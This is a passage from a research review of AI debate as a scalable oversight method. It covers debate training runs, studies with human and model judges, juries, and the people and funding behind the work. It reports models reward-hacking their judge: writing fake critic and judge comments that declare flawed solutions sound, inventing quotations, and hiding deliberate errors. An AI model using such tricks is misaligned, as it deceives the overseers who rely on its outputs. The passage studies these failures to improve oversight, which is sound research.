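They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Let TP and FP be the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and correct answers that it rejects. Then

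MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

For example, suppose a judge accepts 70 of 75 correct answers and 20 of 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 75%, but its MCC is only 0.19, because it accepts nearly everything.

In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. In debate, MCC remained stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. These are the peaks on problems that the models had not trained on:

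| Reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge after a debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer checker (RLVR) | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

RLVR scored 77.30%, debate 74.74% and the baseline 72.63%. RLVR therefore beat the baseline by 4.67 percentage points and debate beat it by 2.11, so debate recovered about 45% of what the developers lost by using a judge instead of known answers.

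That percentage is imprecise because it is a ratio of two small differences. It would be only 23% if debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval, and 66% if the single RLVR run had peaked at the lower end of its own interval. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

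They rightly consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. On a task without known answers, developers cannot tell when accuracy peaks and so cannot stop training at that point, which makes a method that stays near its peak much safer to use.

However, the proposer also changed more slowly in the debate runs, which by itself could have delayed reward hacking. To keep the two-player training stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The three baseline runs differed in their random seeds, so they do not test this explanation.

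Another of the team's measurements makes slower learning unlikely to be the full explanation. They had proposers and critics from one stage of training play against opponents from slightly earlier and later stages. The critic seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training and the proposer at about 40%, the point where accuracy levelled off. A proposer that was merely slower to start hacking should still have been getting better at winning. Even so, a baseline with the lower learning rate would be a valuable check. The players showed no clear sign of cycling through old strategies, which Irving and colleagues had worried about in 2018.

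### What the players learned

The baseline proposer's main trick was to write comments in the voice of the judge or a critic, declaring the solution sound. Such comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One such solution is to a problem about a secretary's in-tray. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the top of a pile in order over the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch, given that letter 8 was typed before lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 arrives immediately after letter 8 is typed and is always typed next. Only the selection of remaining letters from the first seven could then vary, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. The proposer then added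 paragraphs in which an imaginary critic finds no flaws and an imaginary judge calls the solution easy to follow. The real judge accepted the solution. The assumption was wrong, because letter 9 might already be finished or might arrive at any point in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and the total over all selections of letters is 704.

Debate removed most of these tricks, although the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally said a problem was flawed. The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which often persuaded the judge. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, which rarely won a majority of the votes.

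The critic's instructions had almost no lasting effect. One prompt told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and another told it to present the strongest case against every solution. After training, critics with either prompt argued against almost every solution, because training rewarded them for rejections.

The set-up also gave the judge a harder job than the 2018 theory assumes. In the theory, finding a single false step settles the debate. Here the judge had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning, and a solution can still end in the right number despite a bad step. Even when a critic correctly identifies such a step, the judge may have to solve the problem itself.

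### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

The team tested a wider gap between judge and debaters by switching off the judge's private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, which left it hardly able to solve the problems alone. With this judge, the baseline broke down fastest, debate with one critique lasted longer, and debate with a critique and a rebuttal lasted longest. Debate with the rebuttal nearly matched the accuracy that a single critique had achieved with the normal judge.

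With the normal judge, a rebuttal had made no difference in preliminary tests. Elasky and colleagues had also found rebuttals unnecessary when no one trains on the verdicts. They left open whether rebuttals might help in training, and the weak-judge result suggests they can.

Neither player argued as the designers had hoped. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the proposer answered in bold type and capital letters. The rebuttal still helped, because the judge paid more attention to mathematical details with it than without it.

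In a further test, the team gave the players instructions that conflicted with the purpose of the training. It told the proposer to give a wrong answer and conceal the error. At first the proposer obeyed, though it sometimes mentioned in its solution that it was supposed to be wrong. As training went on, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with normal instructions. With the weakened judge, the team also told the critic to mislead. This critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them as real, but the proposer still improved about as much.

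Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training incentives override prompted misalignment. This is true, but it was also true of the baseline, because in both set-ups solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win than hiding an error. As before, debate reached a higher peak and its judge held up better. The team calls the test mild and leaves misbehaviour learned in earlier training for future work. A model with its own reasons to deceive might persist for longer, and two copies of it might cooperate against the judge.

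### Keeping the critic under control

In preliminary runs without word limits, the critic learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long arguments. Its critiques kept getting longer, and it soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. They believe that judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training with current models unless the rules restrain the players.

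The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer must prepare for any attack. Limiting the critique to 50 to 150 words was enough to balance the game, and the critic could still search for errors at length because its private reasoning had no such limit. But a short critique leaves little room to explain a subtle error, and a proposer could in principle learn to make mistakes that nobody can expose in 150 words.

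Letting the debaters call a draw gave results similar to or worse than the baseline. Two ways of protecting the judge without a critic also failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, and making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

*RLAC* (2025) instead trains a critic to name a specific requirement that it expects the output to violate. An external validator checks whether the output violates it, and the result is used to train both the critic and the model that produced the output. Bold type and accusations do not increase the critic's reward, because the validator checks only the requirement. The method therefore needs a validator that can settle the point in dispute. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters' arguments were supposed to narrow even a large question to a point that could be settled.

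The judge may limit how much a critic can learn. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic using the correct answers and kept the proposer fixed. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. Evidently, the critic could recognize many errors but could not convince the judge of them. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

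### Does the critic need to learn?

Google DeepMind and Arcadia Alignment seem to disagree about whether the critic must be trained alongside the proposer. Kenton and colleagues concluded that it must, because a fixed critic did no better than no critic in their preliminary runs. Gould and colleagues found that a fixed critic provided nearly all the benefit.

The difference could arise because best-of-N applies much less optimization than reinforcement learning. In a long training run, a fixed critic is part of a fixed grading system, and the proposer has time to learn that system's weaknesses.

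The Google DeepMind team repeated its runs with only a fifth of the problems, and the results support this explanation. Models trained with RLVR were much less accurate on new problems than on the ones used in training. The models that learned from a judge showed a smaller gap in reward between familiar and new problems. Kenton and colleagues infer that skill at fooling a judge generalizes more easily than skill at mathematics, because the same trick works on many problems. Reinforcement learning rewards such general tricks, and best-of-N cannot detect them.

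But the Google DeepMind runs with fixed critics were preliminary, and the two groups used different models and tasks. Answering the question would require a full training run that compares a fixed critic with one that learns, under the same word limit.

### Do the two training studies conflict?

Wells and colleagues reported that judge hacking got worse during debate training, while Kenton and colleagues reported that debate reduces it. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

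| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | The starting model could already solve most problems, given enough room to reason | The starting model had much to learn |
| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens | Not shortened to weaken the model |
| Critique | At most 768 tokens per turn, in one or two turns | 50 to 150 words, in one turn |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
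| Verdicts during training | Rejected more and more correct answers | Stayed about as reliable as at the start |
| Proposer accuracy | Rose | Rose, then stayed near its peak |

Kenton and colleagues emphasize problem difficulty. They think the problems in the other study were too easy for Qwen3-30B, which led Wells's group to weaken the model by cutting its reasoning short. Some of the gain in accuracy might then reflect the model learning to finish its reasoning within the limit. Easy problems also encourage the critic to bluff, because when most solutions are correct, it usually has to attack a correct solution to win.

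The limit on critique length probably matters more. A critic with 768 tokens can write several hundred words, and in the long game it could do so twice. Google DeepMind's critic also learned to hack the judge when it had no limit, on harder problems and with a stronger judge. Speaking last cannot be the whole cause, because the critic also spoke last in Google DeepMind's successful runs.

The two studies still differ on proposer accuracy, which collapsed in Google DeepMind's unrestricted runs but kept rising in the other study. Perhaps it kept rising because the Llama judge always retained some ability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, whereas when a critic wins almost every debate, the proposer gets nearly the same reward whatever it writes. The other study's runs were also shorter and might have ended before any collapse. Nobody has varied difficulty, reasoning length and critique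 length one at a time, so these explanations remain guesses.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) later reviewed the evidence and called debate a promising way to train models, but listed judge exploitation as an open challenge. That is a fair reading of both studies. Google DeepMind's result is the best evidence so far that debate training can improve a model's answers without rewarding it for matching known answers. But the result depended on a word limit that the team had to find by trial and error, on problems where they could check whether it was working.

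### Models in every judge's seat

The judges in these experiments were all general-purpose models with written instructions, rather than humans. Irving and colleagues had planned in 2018 to train judges to predict human verdicts, but these models had no such training. Wells and colleagues assume that developers would first fine-tune a judge to agree with people on a limited number of debates, but had not yet done so themselves.

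Kenton and colleagues would instead have people write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules when something goes wrong. These experiments cannot show how people would have judged the debates. Some people might have dismissed a critic that writes in capital letters about a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

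## New studies with human judges, 2025–2026

Researchers kept testing debate with human judges after debate training resumed. Buhl and colleagues had made "good human input" a condition of their safety case, and training runs with a model as judge cannot show whether that condition holds. These studies now mainly test whether people's verdicts are a sound basis for training and whether a model's verdicts could replace them.

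Earlier experiments had not tested what happens when a judge has already taken a side. Michael and colleagues noted that their judges began each debate with no strong opinions about the stories. Irving and Askell had warned in 2019 that debaters might learn to exploit a judge's prejudices.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half the judges accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. The judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources the researchers supplied, and judges could ask questions. In consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned answer, which was right in half of the sessions. Judges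 answered before and after each of the 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Format | Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate | Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Debate | All | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy | Mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Consultancy | Sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Consultancy | All | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. A lone consultant made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges somewhat more accurate. Mainstream judges were therefore 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while the difference for sceptical judges was 4.7 points and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.2). Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate helped mainstream judges most, but the gap between the groups comes from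 their different responses to consultancy.

When a lone consultant argued against a judge's answer, the judge abandoned a correct answer about half the time and switched from a wrong answer to the right one 75% of the time. Consultants were therefore more persuasive when they argued for the truth, even without an opponent, but the difference was too small to make consultancy safe.

Debate protected correct answers much better than consultancy did. Among judges who were at least 70% confident at the start, 13% of correct answers became wrong after a debate, compared with 27% after consultancy. Debate was no better at correcting confident mistakes. It corrected 33% of them and consultancy corrected 42%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is a weakness for training, because a debater can expect to win by arguing for a false claim that most people confidently believe.

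Judges were overconfident in both formats. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so their stated probabilities were only slightly better than this baseline after debate and were worse after consultancy.

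The study was also a milder test of prejudice than its design suggests. Sceptical judges started out almost as accurate as mainstream ones, so people's general attitude to COVID-19 had little effect on their answers to these claims. The study used only model judges for climate claims.

### Unfamiliar science without a hidden text

María Victoria Carro and colleagues designed their experiment so that a judge's general belief would matter more. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, about supersonic airliners in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and then decided the idea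 was not viable. People who believe that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the false statement. About half the judges held the correct general belief on their topic.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, in three turns of at most 100 words each. They had no hidden text to quote from. The judges were 507 people recruited online. Each saw only one session, so they couldn't apply what they learned in one debate to another. The table gives accuracy before and after the session. In the last two rows, "after" means after reading the debate but before a group discussion.

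| Condition | Before | After | Significant after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes (*p* = 0.028) |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | No (*p* = 0.118) |
| Debate, before discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | No |

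The 16-point gain in the second row is the main result, but it probably overstates the effect of debate. Of the 92 people in this group, 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. The group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps by bad luck, and an unlucky group tends to improve when it answers again. Its final accuracy has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it is not clearly above chance or above the 48.8% that judges reached after consultancy.

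The other groups make the result more believable. People in the last two rows also read a debate and then answered the question it was about. Across all three groups that did this, average accuracy rose from 48% to 58%. A gain of ten percentage points is a more plausible estimate than sixteen, and still useful for people who had no special knowledge and read only a few hundred words.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related subtopics, since accuracy was similar in the second and third rows. The evidence is weak, because the difference could be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, and the 58.4% accuracy was not significantly better than guessing.

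As in the study by Khan and colleagues, confident verdicts were more reliable. Accuracy was 61.3% across all verdicts in this analysis and 74% among those with at least 75% confidence. In Khan's study, verdicts that met the same threshold were 94% accurate. Verified quotations from a story probably gave judges in that study much better grounds for being sure.

The task leaves out most of what makes oversight hard. A judge could answer each question by looking up a fact, without following a long chain of reasoning. The debaters argued for assigned sides and were not trained on the verdicts. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. At least one of the general statements they count as true, that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, is open to dispute.

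### Deferring to a model that is usually right

Both studies used a consultant that was wrong half the time, which penalized judges for trusting it. A real supervisor will usually know that the AI system answers most hard questions correctly, and may stop looking for its errors. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this situation and found no benefit from the simple methods they tried.

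Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing Bowman's 2022 experiment, in which people who chatted with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On the general-knowledge questions, participants who answered correctly had taken fewer turns with the model than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and accuracy was highest when participants had not talked to the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy does better than either the person or the model alone while each knows things the other doesn't, but it provides no oversight once the model knows everything the person knows.

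In a first experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with the help of GPT-3.5. Half of them also read a one-turn debate, in which the model argued for each of the two possible answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, which was significantly worse. Those who also read the debates were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

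The main experiment gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. They saw an answer from GPT-4 and could research it online. Half of them also received questions from GPT-4 meant to guide their research. The guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

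Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to these simple methods and did not test multi-turn debates. Recchia also co-authored a study of debate itself, *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

The null results are compatible with the positive ones because the comparisons differ. Judges can do better with a debate than with an adviser who lies half the time, but no better than with the adviser's honest opinion. In the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, slightly weaker models answered between 85% and 93% of the questions correctly without a debate. A person who asked Opus directly would therefore probably have done far better than the people who read it arguing both sides, who were right 57.6% of the time. This is a strong argument against using such debates to get answers, but a weaker one against debate training,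 which only needs verdicts that favour right answers over wrong ones.

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether judges reject an answer for the right reason. The critique of a random-walk formula in Arcadia Alignment's experiment won with a false calculation, and a study that only counts verdicts would record it as a success. For *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), experts checked long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, and marked or described the errors in flawed ones. One subset consists of arguments that classify a program correctly but misidentify its errors. Researchers could use such data to find out why judges do worse on harder questions. Judges may be struggling to follow the arguments, or debaters may be winning more often with false objections, and only the second would train debaters to be dishonest.

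### Can a model judge stand in for a person?

Three studies have put human and model judges through similar debates. The figures are accuracy after the debate.

| Study | Subject | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Stories hidden from the judge | 88% | 76% (GPT-4-Turbo) |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | 70.1% | 69.8%, or 78.5% with personas |
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar science | 57.6% | 90.4% (GPT-5.2), 78.9% (Claude Sonnet 4), 47.5% (Gemma 3 4B) |

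People did better when nobody could know the answer in advance, while models mostly did better when the facts were probably in their training data. In the last study, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were right about 85% of the time before the debate, and Gemma 72%. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 5.6 points (*p* = 0.044) and lowered Gemma's by 25 points (*p* < 0.01). Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by six points, but the drop was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.068).

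Models that start at 85% cannot show how people who start near 50% will respond, so both groups of researchers tried to make models judge more like people. Rahman and colleagues gave their model judges personas with demographic details and beliefs about COVID-19. This raised the models' accuracy to 78.5%, compared with about 70% for the human judges. They see this as a sign that such judges could help to supervise advanced models, but the difference in accuracy also shows that the personas did not reproduce human judgement.

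Carro and colleagues instructed model judges to hold a true or a false general belief, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50%. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro by ten points (*p* < 0.001) and of GPT-4o by seven (*p* = 0.022), gains similar to those of the human judges. It had almost no overall effect on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief fell from 13% to 8%.

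The claim in the paper's title that weaker models do not correct their judgements is therefore too sweeping. The instructions may also explain some of the failures. They told the model to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave it good enough reasons, and a model might follow the first part at the expense of the second. A person who holds a mistaken belief about supersonic aircraft has not been told to defend it.

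Even if a model were as accurate as human judges, it could still be a poor substitute for them. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time will disagree on 60% of the questions if they are never wrong on the same one. Debate training pushes debaters to exploit their judge's errors, so a substitute has to make roughly the same errors as people on the same questions. Otherwise the debaters will learn to exploit weaknesses that people don't have, as they did in the training runs with model judges, and the developers will learn nothing about the weaknesses of human judges.

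### What the UK institute wants to find out

UK AISI expects cognitive science to cover the human side of its safety case, which its theorems can only assume. Irving set out the priorities in August 2025 for The Alignment Project, the institute's research fund. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* accepts that people who rate AI outputs have biases, limited attention and moral blind spots. The problem is to collect and combine their judgements so that the resulting training signal is still good. Among the questions it lists are:

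- whether to give more weight to confident judgements, or to people whose confidence is well calibrated;
- whether pooling several people's judgements helps, and whether they should discuss them first;
- whether more time to reflect improves judgements enough to make up for collecting fewer of them;
- which questions people should put to a strong model to find out if its answer is right;
- whether people ignore weaker AI assistants or follow them slavishly.

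UK AISI also wants researchers to run the newer forms of debate with people. Cross-examination was OpenAI's remedy for ambiguous arguments, but later human studies such as Michael's did not use it. Nobody had tested prover-estimator debate with human participants when the list appeared. A third proposal is to make small changes to what judges see and measure how often the outcome changes. This would provide evidence on stability, which Buhl and colleagues had to assume without support.

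The institute's staff have since made a broader case. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (May 2026), argue that human judgements enter at every stage of alignment training, from choosing data to auditing the finished system, yet researchers have hardly examined them. They name five bottlenecks:

- judgement that is biased and depends on context;
- values that are plural and contested;
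- limited attention and throughput;
- limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise;
- limited expertise for checking answers.

Debate experiments have concentrated on the last of these, though the two studies of prior beliefs added some evidence on the first. Psychologists know of other distortions that might affect a judge. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by some of the same researchers, mentions that an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, and that people often stop searching once they find something good enough. Stopping early would matter in a debate if the decisive objection came late.

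Few experiments have tested debate on contested values, although Irving and colleagues asked for experiments on value judgements in 2018. This is partly because the questions people feel most strongly about often have no agreed answer against which to score a verdict. Carro and colleagues kept to factual questions for this reason and plan a separate study of subjective ones, which would measure bias and fairness instead of accuracy.

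### Juries

Pooling judgements has attracted the most attention because it might protect against judge hacking. The outcome of a recursive debate can depend on a single human judgement, and a dishonest debater could steer the debate towards one that people tend to get wrong. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* tries to make the debate tolerate a small fraction of such errors. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, calls urgently for solutions, and argues that diverse juries may reduce the risk.

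According to an old argument in probability theory, a jury is more accurate than a single juror if its members are usually right and tend to make different errors. If each juror is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a jury of three that decides by majority will be right 65% of the time, and a jury of seven 71%. If all the jurors make the same errors, seven are no better than one. And if each is right only 40% of the time on some class of questions, a jury of seven with independent errors will be right only 29% of the time.

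The human results are modestly encouraging. Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of people who had read the same kind of debate and recalculated the accuracy of each group's decision:

| Voting rule | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains were statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), and 65.3% was the human judges' highest accuracy in the study. Most of the gain came from the debate. After reading it, individuals in this pool were right 61.3% of the time, so voting added only one to four points. The percentages fit 72 groups, in which case weighting by confidence produced two more correct decisions than simple voting. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked to one another and 62.2% afterwards.

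With model judges, increasing the number of jurors from three to seven did not significantly change the accuracy of any voting or discussion method. In most of these experiments, all the jurors were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the case where the theory predicts no benefit. The design also limited what a vote could achieve, because in half the juries the researchers gave the false belief to a majority of jurors, by a margin of one. Jurors who kept to their instructions would therefore produce a correct majority half the time.

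Discussion led some jurors to give in to the majority. In juries made up of three copies of the same model, a juror in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for a juror in the majority. When the jury had to reach a consensus, the minority juror gave in 54% of the time, and discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But in juries of seven that combined different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (*p* = 0.006). The experiment did not separate the effect of the models from that of the personas, and it did not test voting by mixed juries.

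Carro and colleagues also noticed that, among identical models, jurors with the right answer gave in more often than jurors with the wrong one. They suggest that falsehood may be more persuasive when both sides are equally matched, which would undermine the central claim of the 2018 proposal. But the difference was not statistically significant after they adjusted for the jurors' confidence (*p* = 0.22). The jurors also argued from beliefs the researchers had assigned them and got no reward for exposing an error.

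Finding jurors whose errors differ may be harder with models than with people. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the concern that AI outputs are more correlated than human ones. Juries that mix people and models are one compromise, but in Carro's experiment, discussion with two different models raised people's accuracy only from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a statistically significant increase.

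The debaters argued for fixed statements that the researchers had written, and none of them looked for weaknesses in these juries. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial to test judges on the worst claims a debater could steer towards. Training a debater against a human jury would reward it for finding questions that most jurors get wrong, and adding more jurors of the same kind makes the verdict on those questions worse.

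## Staff, funding and tools behind the changes

Papers on debate mostly attribute changes in emphasis to earlier results, such as the discovery of obfuscated arguments. But the researchers also changed employers, found new funders and got access to better models. Dates help separate these possible causes by ruling out anything that happened after a change, though something that happened before it may still have had no effect.

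### Where the researchers went

Most of the dates below come from Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* (2024) and Irving's *Reflections on AISI* (2026).

| Researcher | Main employers during and after the first work on debate |
|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI from 2017, DeepMind by 2022, UK AISI from April 2024, Resolution from June 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, then the Alignment Research Center, which he founded; head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute by 2024 |
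| Dario Amodei | OpenAI, then Anthropic, which he co-founded in 2021 |
| Amanda Askell | OpenAI, then Anthropic by 2024 |
| Elizabeth Barnes | OpenAI until at least April 2021; later founded METR, which evaluates AI models |
| Samuel Bowman | NYU, and also Anthropic by 2023 |
| Jacob Pfau | NYU by 2022, UK AISI by April 2025, Resolution from June 2026 |

By 2024, none of the three people who proposed debate still worked at OpenAI. Amodei and Askell had gone to Anthropic, which joined Bowman's group at NYU in studying debate. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman credits the 2018 paper and later work by Irving, Askell and Barnes as sources of the joint agenda. This doesn't show that Amodei or Askell asked anyone at Anthropic to pursue those ideas.

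Amodei may have felt less need for debate than Irving did. Irving told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the two had disagreed since 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving doubted this would hold once models surpassed their human supervisors. Anthropic still trained debaters in 2023.

Pfau's career connects several of the later projects. According to the NYU Center for Data Science, Pfau was a doctoral student in 2022 in the alignment group that Bowman and He He supervised. Pfau joined UK AISI while still an NYU student and helped write its safety case. In June 2026 Irving, Pfau and others founded Resolution, a non-profit alignment research organisation that they first called Sequent.

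Pfau also posted two of the 2026 studies on the forum LessWrong: the training runs by Wells and colleagues and Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments. Pfau did Arcadia's follow-up analysis of what the extra critiques contributed. The group that trained debaters in 2026 therefore overlapped with the people who had worked on debate earlier.

### Irving's account of the slow years

In July 2022 Daniel Filan asked Irving on the podcast AXRP what had happened to debate. Irving, who led DeepMind's scalable alignment team, said he was still "building up towards it". His team had not yet built a system for long debates with many rounds, so most questions about whether debate would work remained open.

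Irving described some of the team's other projects as parts of that system, including GopherCite, a language model that supports its answers with quotations from sources it has looked up. A debate has to end on facts the judge can check, and Irving thought common knowledge supplied too few of them. He was also recruiting machine-learning researchers, software engineers and a cognitive scientist, the last because the design of a debate depends on how people behave.

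In The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government* (2026), Irving regretted that little research with human participants had followed Barnes's experiments. He said that he had failed to get it started at DeepMind and that "we missed a number of years."

Nobody built the full system because language models were too weak. Irving said that even in 2024, and perhaps early 2025, they could not manage more than about two rounds of debate. The lack of experiments with human debaters is more likely due to staffing and priorities, perhaps together with discouragement over obfuscated arguments, since those experiments did not depend on capable models. OpenAI held its 2019 debates without a language model, and Parrish and colleagues hired writers to argue in 2022.

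The models' limits may also have affected the design of later studies. The 2018 paper described hypothetical debates with dozens of exchanges, but the debates that researchers used for training in 2026 had only one or two. The 2026 teams had evidence that longer debates often added little, so the dates alone don't establish whether the models' limits forced them to keep debates short.

### Who paid for the work

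OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic employed their own debate researchers, and companies rarely publish the cost of a single research project. More is known about public and philanthropic funding.

In its 2025 post on systematic human error, UK AISI invited non-profits and academics to apply for grants of up to £200,000. Its larger fund, The Alignment Project, published its research topics in August 2025. Total funding had reached £27 million when the fund announced its first 60 grants, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund covers alignment in general, so debate can have received only part of this money.

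The other main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Elasky and colleagues thank it for supporting their study of weak judges, without giving an amount. In July 2026 it made a much bigger commitment to Irving's new organisation. The terms appear in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*:

- $108 million as a base, including a small budget for grants to other researchers;
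- $52 million more, depending on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs.

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at the start, and the two went from first conversation to confirmed grant in six weeks. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving calls this its largest AI safety grant ever.

Only a fraction of Resolution's funding will go to debate. Irving listed six initial research areas to 80,000 Hours: learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, the personas that models adopt, agent foundations, and philosophy. Debate is one of several methods within scalable oversight, which would get $18 million if Resolution split the base grant equally among the six areas. Resolution plans no large training runs. It intends to spend its computing budget on small and medium-sized experiments and on models that help with the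 research, especially with proofs, which a computer can check.

### What became affordable

In 2022 a researcher who wanted to train a strong language model usually had to work at a company that owned one. Irving's example on AXRP was DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). DeepMind had spent months training it on a large cluster of chips. It took up 140 gigabytes of memory and ran across many machines, and Irving was hiring software engineers partly to keep such systems working. To save memory, his team often retrained only about a fifth of a model's layers.

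Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, removed much of this obstacle. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and Arnesen and colleagues published results with trained Llama 3 debaters that September. By 2026 outside researchers could train much stronger models, as Wells and colleagues did with Qwen3-30B.

*Research update* refers readers to Tinker's documentation for details of the training algorithm, which suggests that the team used Tinker, a service that Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025. Researchers write the training procedure and the company runs it on its own hardware, so the team probably did not need its own machines. Thinking Machines also gave Elasky and colleagues free credits for their experiments, which involved no training.

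When Irving left DeepMind in December 2023, he believed most of the safety research he would want to do belonged inside AI companies, which had the best models and the most computing power. He calls this "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*, although he still thinks companies are the best place for work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning. The 2026 studies fit this revised view, since small groups could train debaters but Google DeepMind did the largest and most informative runs.

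Training was still expensive enough to affect what the small groups did. Wells and colleagues warn that the cost of reinforcement learning rises quickly, and first tested their prompts on debates without training. Arcadia Alignment developed its best-of-N method partly so that researchers could test rules for debate before paying for training runs.

Best-of-N also takes a lot of compute. Arcadia sampled 2,500 critiques and 2,500 verdicts per question, or 70,000 of each across all 28 questions, and rebuttals would add more.

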